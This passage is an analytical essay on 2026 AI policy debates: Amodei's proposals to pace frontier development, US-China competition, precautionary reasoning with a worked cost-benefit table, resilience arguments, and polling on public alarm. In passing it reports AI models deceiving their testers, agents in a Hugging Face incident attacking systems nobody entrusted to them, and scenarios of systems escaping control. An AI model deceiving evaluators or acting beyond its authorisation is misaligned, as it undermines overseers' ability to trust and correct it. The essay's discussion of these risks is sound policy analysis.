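China's foreign ministry also reacted angrily to Amodei's proposal for pacing two days after his essay appeared, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Any Chinese government would object to those measures,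 so Beijing's objection is weak evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown on equal terms.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote in September that AI would probably match him within a year at the work he had spent years perfecting. He reasoned that even if he stopped working or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would end his career anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his conclusion as "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu was thinking about companies and his own job, but Trump reasons the same way about countries. Liu also wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so a call for restraint from Anthropic's chief executive was unlikely to persuade him.

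This evidence makes it unlikely that China would slow down merely because the United States had done so first. That is enough to support the premise when the proposal is for one country to act alone, but it doesn't prove that China would refuse a verified agreement.

### How small the lead is

Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worry that China is eroding the American lead. Some officials fear even a small Chinese lead. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead and called such estimates uncertain. A disclosure rule or a few weeks of testing probably wouldn't use up a lead of several months, but a long pause would.

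Recursive self-improvement provides a good argument for caring about losing even a few weeks. Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that its models then help to build the next generation. A small advantage could grow into a large one, so a month lost in 2026 might matter more than a month lost in 2023. But recursive self-improvement is also one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down, so opponents of regulation who use this argument have accepted a good part of his account of the danger.

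Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, Elliot Leavy combined the premises in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), an attack on Amodei's proposal. Leavy thinks a country can win the AI race either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He believes that pacing threatens both routes.

Leavy's more original argument is about open-weight models. As he reads the plan, somebody must always be in charge of a new model: inspectors look inside the laboratory, the model has to pass tests, and its owner can withdraw it if something goes wrong. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. Leavy says China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. He expects China to gain great leverage over developing countries as they come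 to depend on its technology.

Unlike most versions of the competitiveness argument, this one concerns a specific provision and a specific loss. Download counts overstate the number of users, because one developer may download a model many times. If China already leads in open-weight models, pacing can't give it that lead, though it might stop the United States from regaining it.

Leavy's two ways to win also work against each other. An American company that released its best model as open-weight would give it to every laboratory in China, so a country trying to reach superintelligence first would want to keep that model private. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies themselves seem to be moving toward keeping their best models proprietary. A pacing rule that covered only frontier models would not restrict weaker open-weight models, which might be good enough for much of the developing world.

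Leavy's worry about superintelligence is simpler, because slowing down would obviously delay an American company in reaching it. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In the terms used above, s must not exceed L. That would keep the United States level at worst, provided somebody could measure L. But using up the whole lead would produce a neck-and-neck race, and Anthropic had warned in May that such a race would push companies into skipping safety measures. For pacing to work as Amodei intends, the lead has to grow first.

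### Anthropic's way of protecting the lead

Anthropic proposes to lengthen America's lead mainly through export controls. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models. In the other, they are only a few months ahead, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling it cheaply abroad.

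Computing power accounts for most of the difference between the two. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation), which they access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It wants the government to stop all three practices and promote exports of American AI.

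The paper accepts that leadership in AI brings power and says that democracies must lead, but it recommends protecting their lead by slowing China down, not by relaxing safety rules at home. If export controls added six months to the lead, the United States could adopt a safety rule that delayed it by one or two months and still have a longer lead than before. Anthropic also reverses the usual causal claim, arguing that a longer lead would make safety rules easier to pass because governments in a close race may be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. In November, Amodei accordingly called for legislation and asked Washington not to loosen export controls.

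Anthropic stands to benefit from controls on chips and distillation, because they would hurt its Chinese competitors. Its figure of 12 to 24 months is a forecast of what "may be possible", and whether it comes true depends on how well the controls work and how quickly China learns to make its own chips.

### Leadership through standards

When leadership means writing the world's rules, regulation can be an advantage. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe how Beijing spreads its approach to AI while Washington avoids international bodies. In 2025, Chinese authorities submitted 505 proposals to the two main organisations that set international technical standards, many of them about AI and the internet. China also agreed with the countries of Southeast Asia to launch an AI safety network. Wong and Fedasiuk consider it most important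 that Chinese rules spread with Chinese products. Since 2017, Chinese companies have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries. A ministry that buys Chinese equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may find it convenient to adopt Chinese rules too.

An American company selling AI in such a country might then have to filter its training data and censor political answers, as Chinese companies already do. It could build a special version for that market, leave the market to its Chinese competitors, or comply and accept the damage to its reputation. Google faced this choice in China, where it launched a self-censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew four years later.

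Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write international rules, and they think the hard part will be deciding what Americans want those rules to be. They don't call for any particular domestic law. But a government that has settled on its own rules for testing AI can offer them to other countries as an alternative to China's, which a government that opposes rules in general can't do.

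They offer stronger evidence that China is trying to win than that it is winning. They acknowledge a debate over whether the many proposals reflect skill or just volume. Their examples of Chinese standards spreading are joint standards with Laos and Cambodia and some translations for use in Southeast Asia. They also admit that none of this activity is likely to produce a model that rivals the best American ones.

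### What a small lead is worth

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, disputes the premise that Trump, Leavy and Amodei share. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with such a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard asks how a better model turns into a better air force. However well its models score on benchmarks, a country still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers, organise the military units and move everything to the battlefield.

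Bauschard also asks what the lead is in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to another, so he asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next release.

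Official documents often skip these questions. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, cites a January 2026 memorandum in which the secretary of defence mentions "the AI arms race" as a settled fact in a passage about system architecture. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, note that in early 2025 the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, repeated the description of a new DeepSeek model as AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Fear of a Chinese lead can also be out of proportion, and critics who call AI safety advocacy a moral panic should be willing to test their own fear in the same way.

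The best reply to Bauschard concerns software, where factories matter much less. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in computer programs and combine them into an attack on its own. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. It adds that a government can deploy a new ability like this "in weeks, not years".

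That is close to the kind of gap Bauschard asks for. The ability works on real programs, and a lead of a few months could be enough, because an intruder who gets in before the repair may be able to stay. The reply is much weaker for drones, which still need everything on Bauschard's list. Anthropic itself gives the example of the Chinese military using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It estimates that those models are behind the American frontier, so China evidently didn't need the best model to start using AI this way.

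If the military value of a short lead comes mainly from finding weaknesses first, the kind of rule matters a lot. A limit on training could delay finding them, but a period of testing before public release need not, as long as the people who defend important systems can use the model in the meantime. Anthropic handled Mythos this way, though no law required it to.

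## What safety researchers say precaution is for

Anthropic took a precaution when it let defenders use Mythos before everyone else. It acted against a possible harm before anyone had established how likely or how large that harm was. Most technologies have become safe with rather little precaution. After an aeroplane crashes, investigators find out why, and manufacturers change a part or pilots learn a new procedure. Trial and error works well when society survives the error, can tell what caused it, and has time to fix the cause before the next error.

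Safety researchers think society could not rely on trial and error to deal with some AI disasters. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone learned anything useful from it. A system that had escaped its developers' control might prevent them from correcting the mistake. If AI systems are building their own successors, the next generation could arrive before anyone understood what went wrong with the last.

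Precaution can also give people time to find out whether a danger is real, without first having to believe that it is. A homeowner who smells gas can call an engineer without being certain there is a leak, and the money isn't wasted if there is none.

Both purposes appear in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published with more than twenty colleagues in *Science* in May 2024. The article warned of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control. It noted that governments had taken decades to confront climate change and might not have that long to confront AI. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues wanted developers to bear the burden of showing that their plans kept the risks acceptable, and wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The article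 was mostly about systems that did not yet exist, because AI agents in 2024 were still poor at long tasks.

### What a short delay is worth

A rule passes the test Δp × H > C if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. An example with invented numbers shows how the test applies to a delay.

A company has finished a model that would bring the public $50 billion of benefits in its first three months. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cause an irreversible disaster. The loss would be $200 trillion, or a little under two years of everything the world produces. Three months of testing would halve the chance of disaster to 1 in 2,000, either because the testers find a fault that the company can fix, or because they find one it can't fix and the company keeps the model back. The expected harm avoided is

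(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $200 trillion = $100 billion.

The delay costs $50 billion, less than the expected loss it prevents, so it is worth having. But in 999 cases out of 1,000 the model would have been harmless without the delay, and a critic could count it as a false alarm. A sensible policy towards rare disasters would produce many false alarms, though a foolish policy would too.

The result is easy to reverse:

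| Change to the example | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Worth delaying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $100 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
| The chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, and testing halves it | $10 billion | $50 billion | No |
| The disaster is reversible and costs $2 trillion | $1 billion | $50 billion | No |
| The testers learn nothing useful | Nothing | $50 billion | No |
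| The model's first three months are worth $150 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | No |
| A less careful rival releases a model first, adding a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster | Nothing | $50 billion | No |

Only two of these changes reduce the danger. The others leave the company's model as dangerous as before, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the delay.

If the disaster would cause a loss of $200 trillion and the delay would cost $50 billion, the delay must lower the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 4,000 to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure the risk from AI that finely, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it can't be measured at all. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from earlier accidents, and a poker player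 can calculate odds from the deck. An AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

The size of the loss is just as disputable. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct can make H so large that even the smallest chance of disaster justifies any delay. Andreessen complained about this kind of reasoning, which relies on nobody being able to prove that the disaster won't happen.

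### Acting without probabilities

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a principle for decisions like this in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), with climate change as his main example. He borrowed a rule from John Rawls called maximin, which tells a person to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule for living this would be absurd, since nobody who followed it would ever cross a road. Gardiner thinks it is reasonable only under certain conditions:

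- The people deciding don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust them.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic, and not just imaginable.

The last condition answers Andreessen's complaint because anyone who applies Gardiner's principle has to describe a credible way for the disaster to happen, and being unable to rule it out is not enough. Bengio gave a related answer in "Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously" in July 2024. He was responding to critics who compared the fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Bengio replied that the chance of catastrophe was not tiny.

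Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, made the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He objected to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Keeping a new drug off the market until testing is finished protects people from side effects but leaves sick people untreated, so the strong principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it.

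The strong principle also forbids both releasing an AI model, because it might help someone make a biological weapon, and keeping it back, because it might help someone find a vaccine. Sunstein thinks people miss this conflict because they focus on the most vivid risk and overlook the others. That is close to what critics mean by a panic, and it could equally describe an official who thinks only about China.

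Sunstein still accepted a narrower precautionary principle against catastrophe. It applies to the worst risks when nobody can assign probabilities to them, and it requires governments to consider cost. His position is therefore closer to Gardiner's than it first appears.

The precautionary principle also has a weak version, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment made famous. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law, considers whether a similar principle obliges governments to regulate AI. It observes that opponents of regulation use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action, an inference the Rio version rules out. It also mentions how far precaution can get ahead of the evidence, citing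 a California bill aimed at models so advanced that they "are not yet known to exist".

Which version of the precautionary principle AI researchers need depends on the policy they support. The weak version is enough to support disclosure and a few weeks of testing, because these impose little burden. Pacing requires a substantial sacrifice, so its supporters need some reason to think that the danger is large and that the extra time would reduce it. A full pause needs something like Gardiner's principle, whose second condition is hard to meet because people care a great deal about what AI might give them, including cures for diseases they already have. An advocate of a pause can answer that it would only postpone those gains, which is reasonable for a pause of one year but much less so for one of thirty. It is also unclear whether maximin supports a pause by one country alone, because the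 worst outcome of pausing might be that a careless rival builds the same system.

Deciding what counts as realistic is hard as well. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a similar problem in deciding whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. Under a common form of the precautionary principle, people should give a system low-cost protection once the probability that it is sentient is significant. But someone who can't tell whether a system meets that threshold can't tell whether the principle applies. Gardiner's condition has the same difficulty. Andreessen and Bengio could both accept the principle and still disagree about AI, because Andreessen would deny that loss of control is realistic.

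### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, describes an "evidence dilemma". According to the second edition, published in February 2026, AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

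Some writers treat the dilemma as a reason to act. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank in Washington, concedes that nobody knows whether AI that matches people at everything is possible, but says this does not excuse policymakers from "taking precautions against worst-case outcomes before it is too late". *Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing AI under deep uncertainty, warns that delay also carries risks. Both statements are true, but neither helps a legislator choose a precaution, and the dilemma includes the danger of choosing a bad one.

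In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei refers to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not exactly how the risk would appear or how to test for it. A detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, and helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators could later use the evidence to write more precise rules.

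By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence, mainly because of what Mythos could do to computer security. He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He also wrote that models might one day be more like weaponizable nuclear material and need much stricter rules, but that governments shouldn't adopt such rules too early.

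Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far more sceptical of catastrophe, also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself. They suggest better monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. This is the easiest way out of the dilemma, because a disclosure rule does little harm if the danger is imaginary and is useful if the danger is real. But gathering evidence this way works only for dangers that give some warning. If a kind of misbehaviour appears only in systems capable of irreversible harm, the first incident report could come too late to prevent that harm.

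### What the time would be for

Amodei judges proposals to slow down by what people would do with the extra time. In September, he wrote that supporters of a pause in 2023 had no good answer to that question. He argued that models then were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to fix the alignment of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two to improve alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

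In the worked example, the difference is whether the testers learn anything. Amodei need only claim that a delay in 2023 would have done little to reduce the danger, not that the danger was small then.

His argument covers only alignment research, though. A year's delay in 2023 might have taught researchers little about alignment, but it would have given governments time to hire experts, set up testing bodies and debate legislation. Amodei complained in June that the first policy responses were at least a year behind the technology, and in September he listed time for public deliberation as one benefit of pacing.

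In November, Amodei explained why he expects time to help. He thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong, whereas people often talk as if that chance were fixed. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Careful work plainly reduces the risk from today's models, but nobody has shown that it would do so for systems much more capable than people.

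The November essay proposes five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what each would require:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses any serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or a licensed outside body tests each frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, or even a company's internal use of a model, but only through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
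3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders get roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check a company's safety practices.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For a period after training, a company may not use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that companies that obey the rules should still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

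Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Stanton reports that it also postponed training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario, estimates how much time such measures gain. His figures are medians from the group's forecasting model.

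| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland thinks that putting off the training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although the model may slightly underestimate the delay. The estimates are very uncertain, and they don't measure what Anthropic's engineers will achieve with the time. But even the longer waiting period is only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei says could make such a difference. His fifth principle, pacing, would have to supply most of the rest.

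Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that companies should pause this kind of research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to 50 km/h, though he thought the only safe thing was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he revised his estimate of the speed Amodei was suggesting to 85 km/h.

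Slowing AI development is useful if researchers can foresee dangers early enough to act on them. Amodei implies that they have some of this foresight when he calls current models a gold mine of insight. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. If he is right, a delay of a few months would have some downside and reduce the danger very little. The worked example would then count against the delay, but for almost the opposite of a sceptic's reason.

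### Permissionless innovation and the cost of waiting

Adam Thierer, who co-wrote the primer on AI technopanic, has long opposed precaution. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems if and when they appear, and that governments will never get the best outcomes if they plan around worst-case scenarios.

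This view is attractive partly because the victims of delay are hard to see. People hear about a drug that injures patients, but a patient who dies before somebody invents the right drug doesn't know what would have helped. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, reaching that point one month later would mean half a million more deaths.

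In his reply to objections, Bengio argues that the benefits have to be weighed against the risks. Medical breakthroughs that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a serious chance of everyone dying or losing their freedom. He would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later and spend the time learning to control AI. This argument is persuasive if the chance of disaster is substantial. If the chance is one in a billion, it would not justify a month's delay that led to half a million deaths.

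However, delaying an AI model by a month may not delay new medicines by as much. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. If a model proposes more drugs, they will soon be waiting for clinical trials. He therefore wants stricter rules for AI models but faster approval for the medicines they help discover, for instance by letting regulators accept computer simulations instead of some animal tests. A government that did both might save more lives through quicker trials than it lost through slower models.

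Thierer also accepts that some precaution may be necessary when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Safety researchers would say that the harms they fear are irreversible and catastrophic, but most could not show that these harms are highly probable. Thierer and Bengio therefore disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Thierer would let developers go ahead until someone shows that a system is dangerous, whereas Bengio and his colleagues would make developers show that it is safe first. When neither side can prove its case, as with loss of control at present, the policy depends on who has the burden of proof.

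### Resilience or restraint

A different objection comes from people who take advanced AI seriously but doubt that restraining its developers is the best protection. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They believe that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. They favour a wide range of defences and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

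Kapoor and Narayanan give the fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so confining a dangerous capability to a few companies keeps it from criminals for a few months at most, until they can download it. It is better to strengthen the targets by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair their weaknesses, checking orders for synthetic biology, and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Restricting models relies on a single barrier, which one breakthrough that made training cheap could remove.

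Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, when new kinds of computer worm did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this took a while, and that for a time 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

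This is a good argument about most kinds of misuse, but it is weaker for a harm from which nobody could recover. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a misaligned system would meet the same defences as a human attacker, and that organisations don't let a system make important decisions until it has done well with minor ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to hurry would be out of service long before anyone let it run a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter.

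The robot example is reassuring only if a system that behaves well in minor tasks also behaves well in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor know that AI models can deceive their testers, but consider this an engineering problem that developers can solve. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also attacked systems that nobody had entrusted to them. If research could settle whether the risk is zero, that is a reason to do the research before building the system, which is one purpose of precaution.

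Resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan say it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government is not known for doing any of this well. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers would benefit if models that can break into them arrived a little later. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and Kapoor and Narayanan think voluntary testing before release could help defenders prepare. For the most part, a government can pursue resilience and moderate restraint together.

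It can't do so with open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage their release, because that gives more people the means of defence and prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. They acknowledge that the same policy might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Even with goodwill between the two camps, a legislator has to decide which danger is worse.

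### Modest rules now or harsh ones later

Critics of regulation often say that frightened legislators write bad laws, and advocates of modest rules can use the same premise. Legislators will be most frightened just after a disaster, and a government without trained inspectors, accepted tests or a legal definition of a dangerous model will have few options except a ban. A government that already has these things can look for the fault and correct it. On this view, an AI company has an interest in accepting mild rules early because they make a harsh law less likely.

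*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter now signed by 1,386 AI company employees, makes a similar case for preparation. It calls for an international effort to give society "the option to buy time", but not for anyone to slow down yet. One signer, Jasjeet Sekhon, says that people must build the tools for pacing before they need them. Another, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

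Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that if policymakers don't invest in resilience now, events will force them into more onerous and less effective measures. So someone can think preparation forestalls harsher action without believing in extinction risk. But this is a prediction about politics, and legislators might respond to a disaster with a ban whatever rules they already had.

Modest rules might also lead to harsh ones even without a disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour strong intervention to say where they would stop, and expect demands to keep growing if they can't. Amodei's record gives this worry some support. Anthropic backed disclosure laws in 2025, and he called for mandatory testing in June 2026, pacing in September and a legal speed limit in November. He would say that each step followed new evidence, and the technology did change a great deal in that time.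 But someone who accepted disclosure in 2025 on the understanding that it was enough would have reason to feel misled.

One remedy is to write the conditions into the law. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed in 2024 that strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability levels, and relax if progress slows. Companies would then know in advance what to expect. But the rules would not relax if AI became very capable and turned out to be harmless, so the law would also need an expiry date, or a review at which its supporters had to show that the danger still justified the rules.

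## Is the fear out of proportion to the danger?

A review could judge whether the alarm fits the danger by using Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five features of a moral panic (concern, hostility, consensus, disproportionality and volatility) as a checklist. Critcher (2008) quotes their definitions in *Moral Panic Analysis*. An alarm can have every feature except disproportionality and still be justified. For example, people living below a cracked dam would be worried, angry with its owners and almost unanimous, and they would calm down as soon as engineers repaired it.

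### Concern

To identify a moral panic, Goode and Ben-Yehuda first look for heightened worry about a group's behavior and its consequences. The evidence they accept includes opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys with random samples and found that more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one in all five. He left out polls of people who sign up to answer questions online, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew Research Center, with a random sample, found 3%. Pew has asked much the same question about AI since 2021, when people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to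 one.

Two polls from September asked about matters closer to the safety debate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on the speed of development by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers human survival.

| Pollster | Dates and sample (2026) | Question | Answers |
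|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June; 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned 52%, more excited 9%, a middle answer 37% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8%, about right 25% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
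| Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | Is AI a good or a bad thing for society? | "Extremely bad" 17%, "extremely good" 2% |

In the third row, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival. But the question was about something that "could potentially" happen, so someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", given what is at stake. The answers don't show how likely people think the disaster is, or how much they would give up to prevent it.

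When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Many people also worry about jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young adults' growing wariness to the same worry.

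Concern about AI is high, but a critic who cites Pew's 52% as evidence of panic about extinction is probably counting many people who are worried about their jobs.

### Hostility

The second criterion is hostility towards people the public has come to see as enemies of respectable society. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without such a folk devil. In the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s, the folk devils were drug dealers, hippies and Timothy Leary, who promoted the drug.

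The people who build AI fit the role of folk devil better than an AI model does, since nobody can shame a model or put it on trial. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. But distrust is milder than hostility, and these leaders are rich and well connected, unlike the teenagers in Cohen's seaside towns.

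There is plenty of hostility about AI, but the public has not settled on one enemy. Some of the fiercest language comes from people who think the fear is absurd. Sharp calls AI's leaders "zealous ideologues" and wants everyone to treat them as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong". Amodei builds the technology people fear and also warns about it, so both camps can be angry with him.

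### Consensus

Goode and Ben-Yehuda require less agreement than Cohen described. They ask only for a minimal consensus, across society or in some part of it, that the threat is real, serious and the fault of the wrongdoers.

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly (76% and 54%, according to Labow), and similar shares of both parties want the government to make human control of AI a high priority. They differ more about the importance of competing with other countries. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, with 9% against. The parties agree less about how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious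 between 18 and 21 September.

Political and business leaders openly disagree about the danger, and even one person's position can be unclear. Jensen Huang said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, and later put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

Yet such disagreement is weak evidence that there is no panic. Garland argues that in the early 1960s a small number of newspapers and broadcasters and a fairly cohesive establishment could make the public reaction look unanimous. Since then the media have multiplied, and experts and activists are usually ready to contest an alarm. A dispute that might once have been a moral panic is now often a culture war, with groups of comparable strength fighting over whose values should prevail. If hardly any alarm can now produce consensus,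 the lack of consensus about AI doesn't show that people are thinking calmly about it.

AI researchers are divided too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

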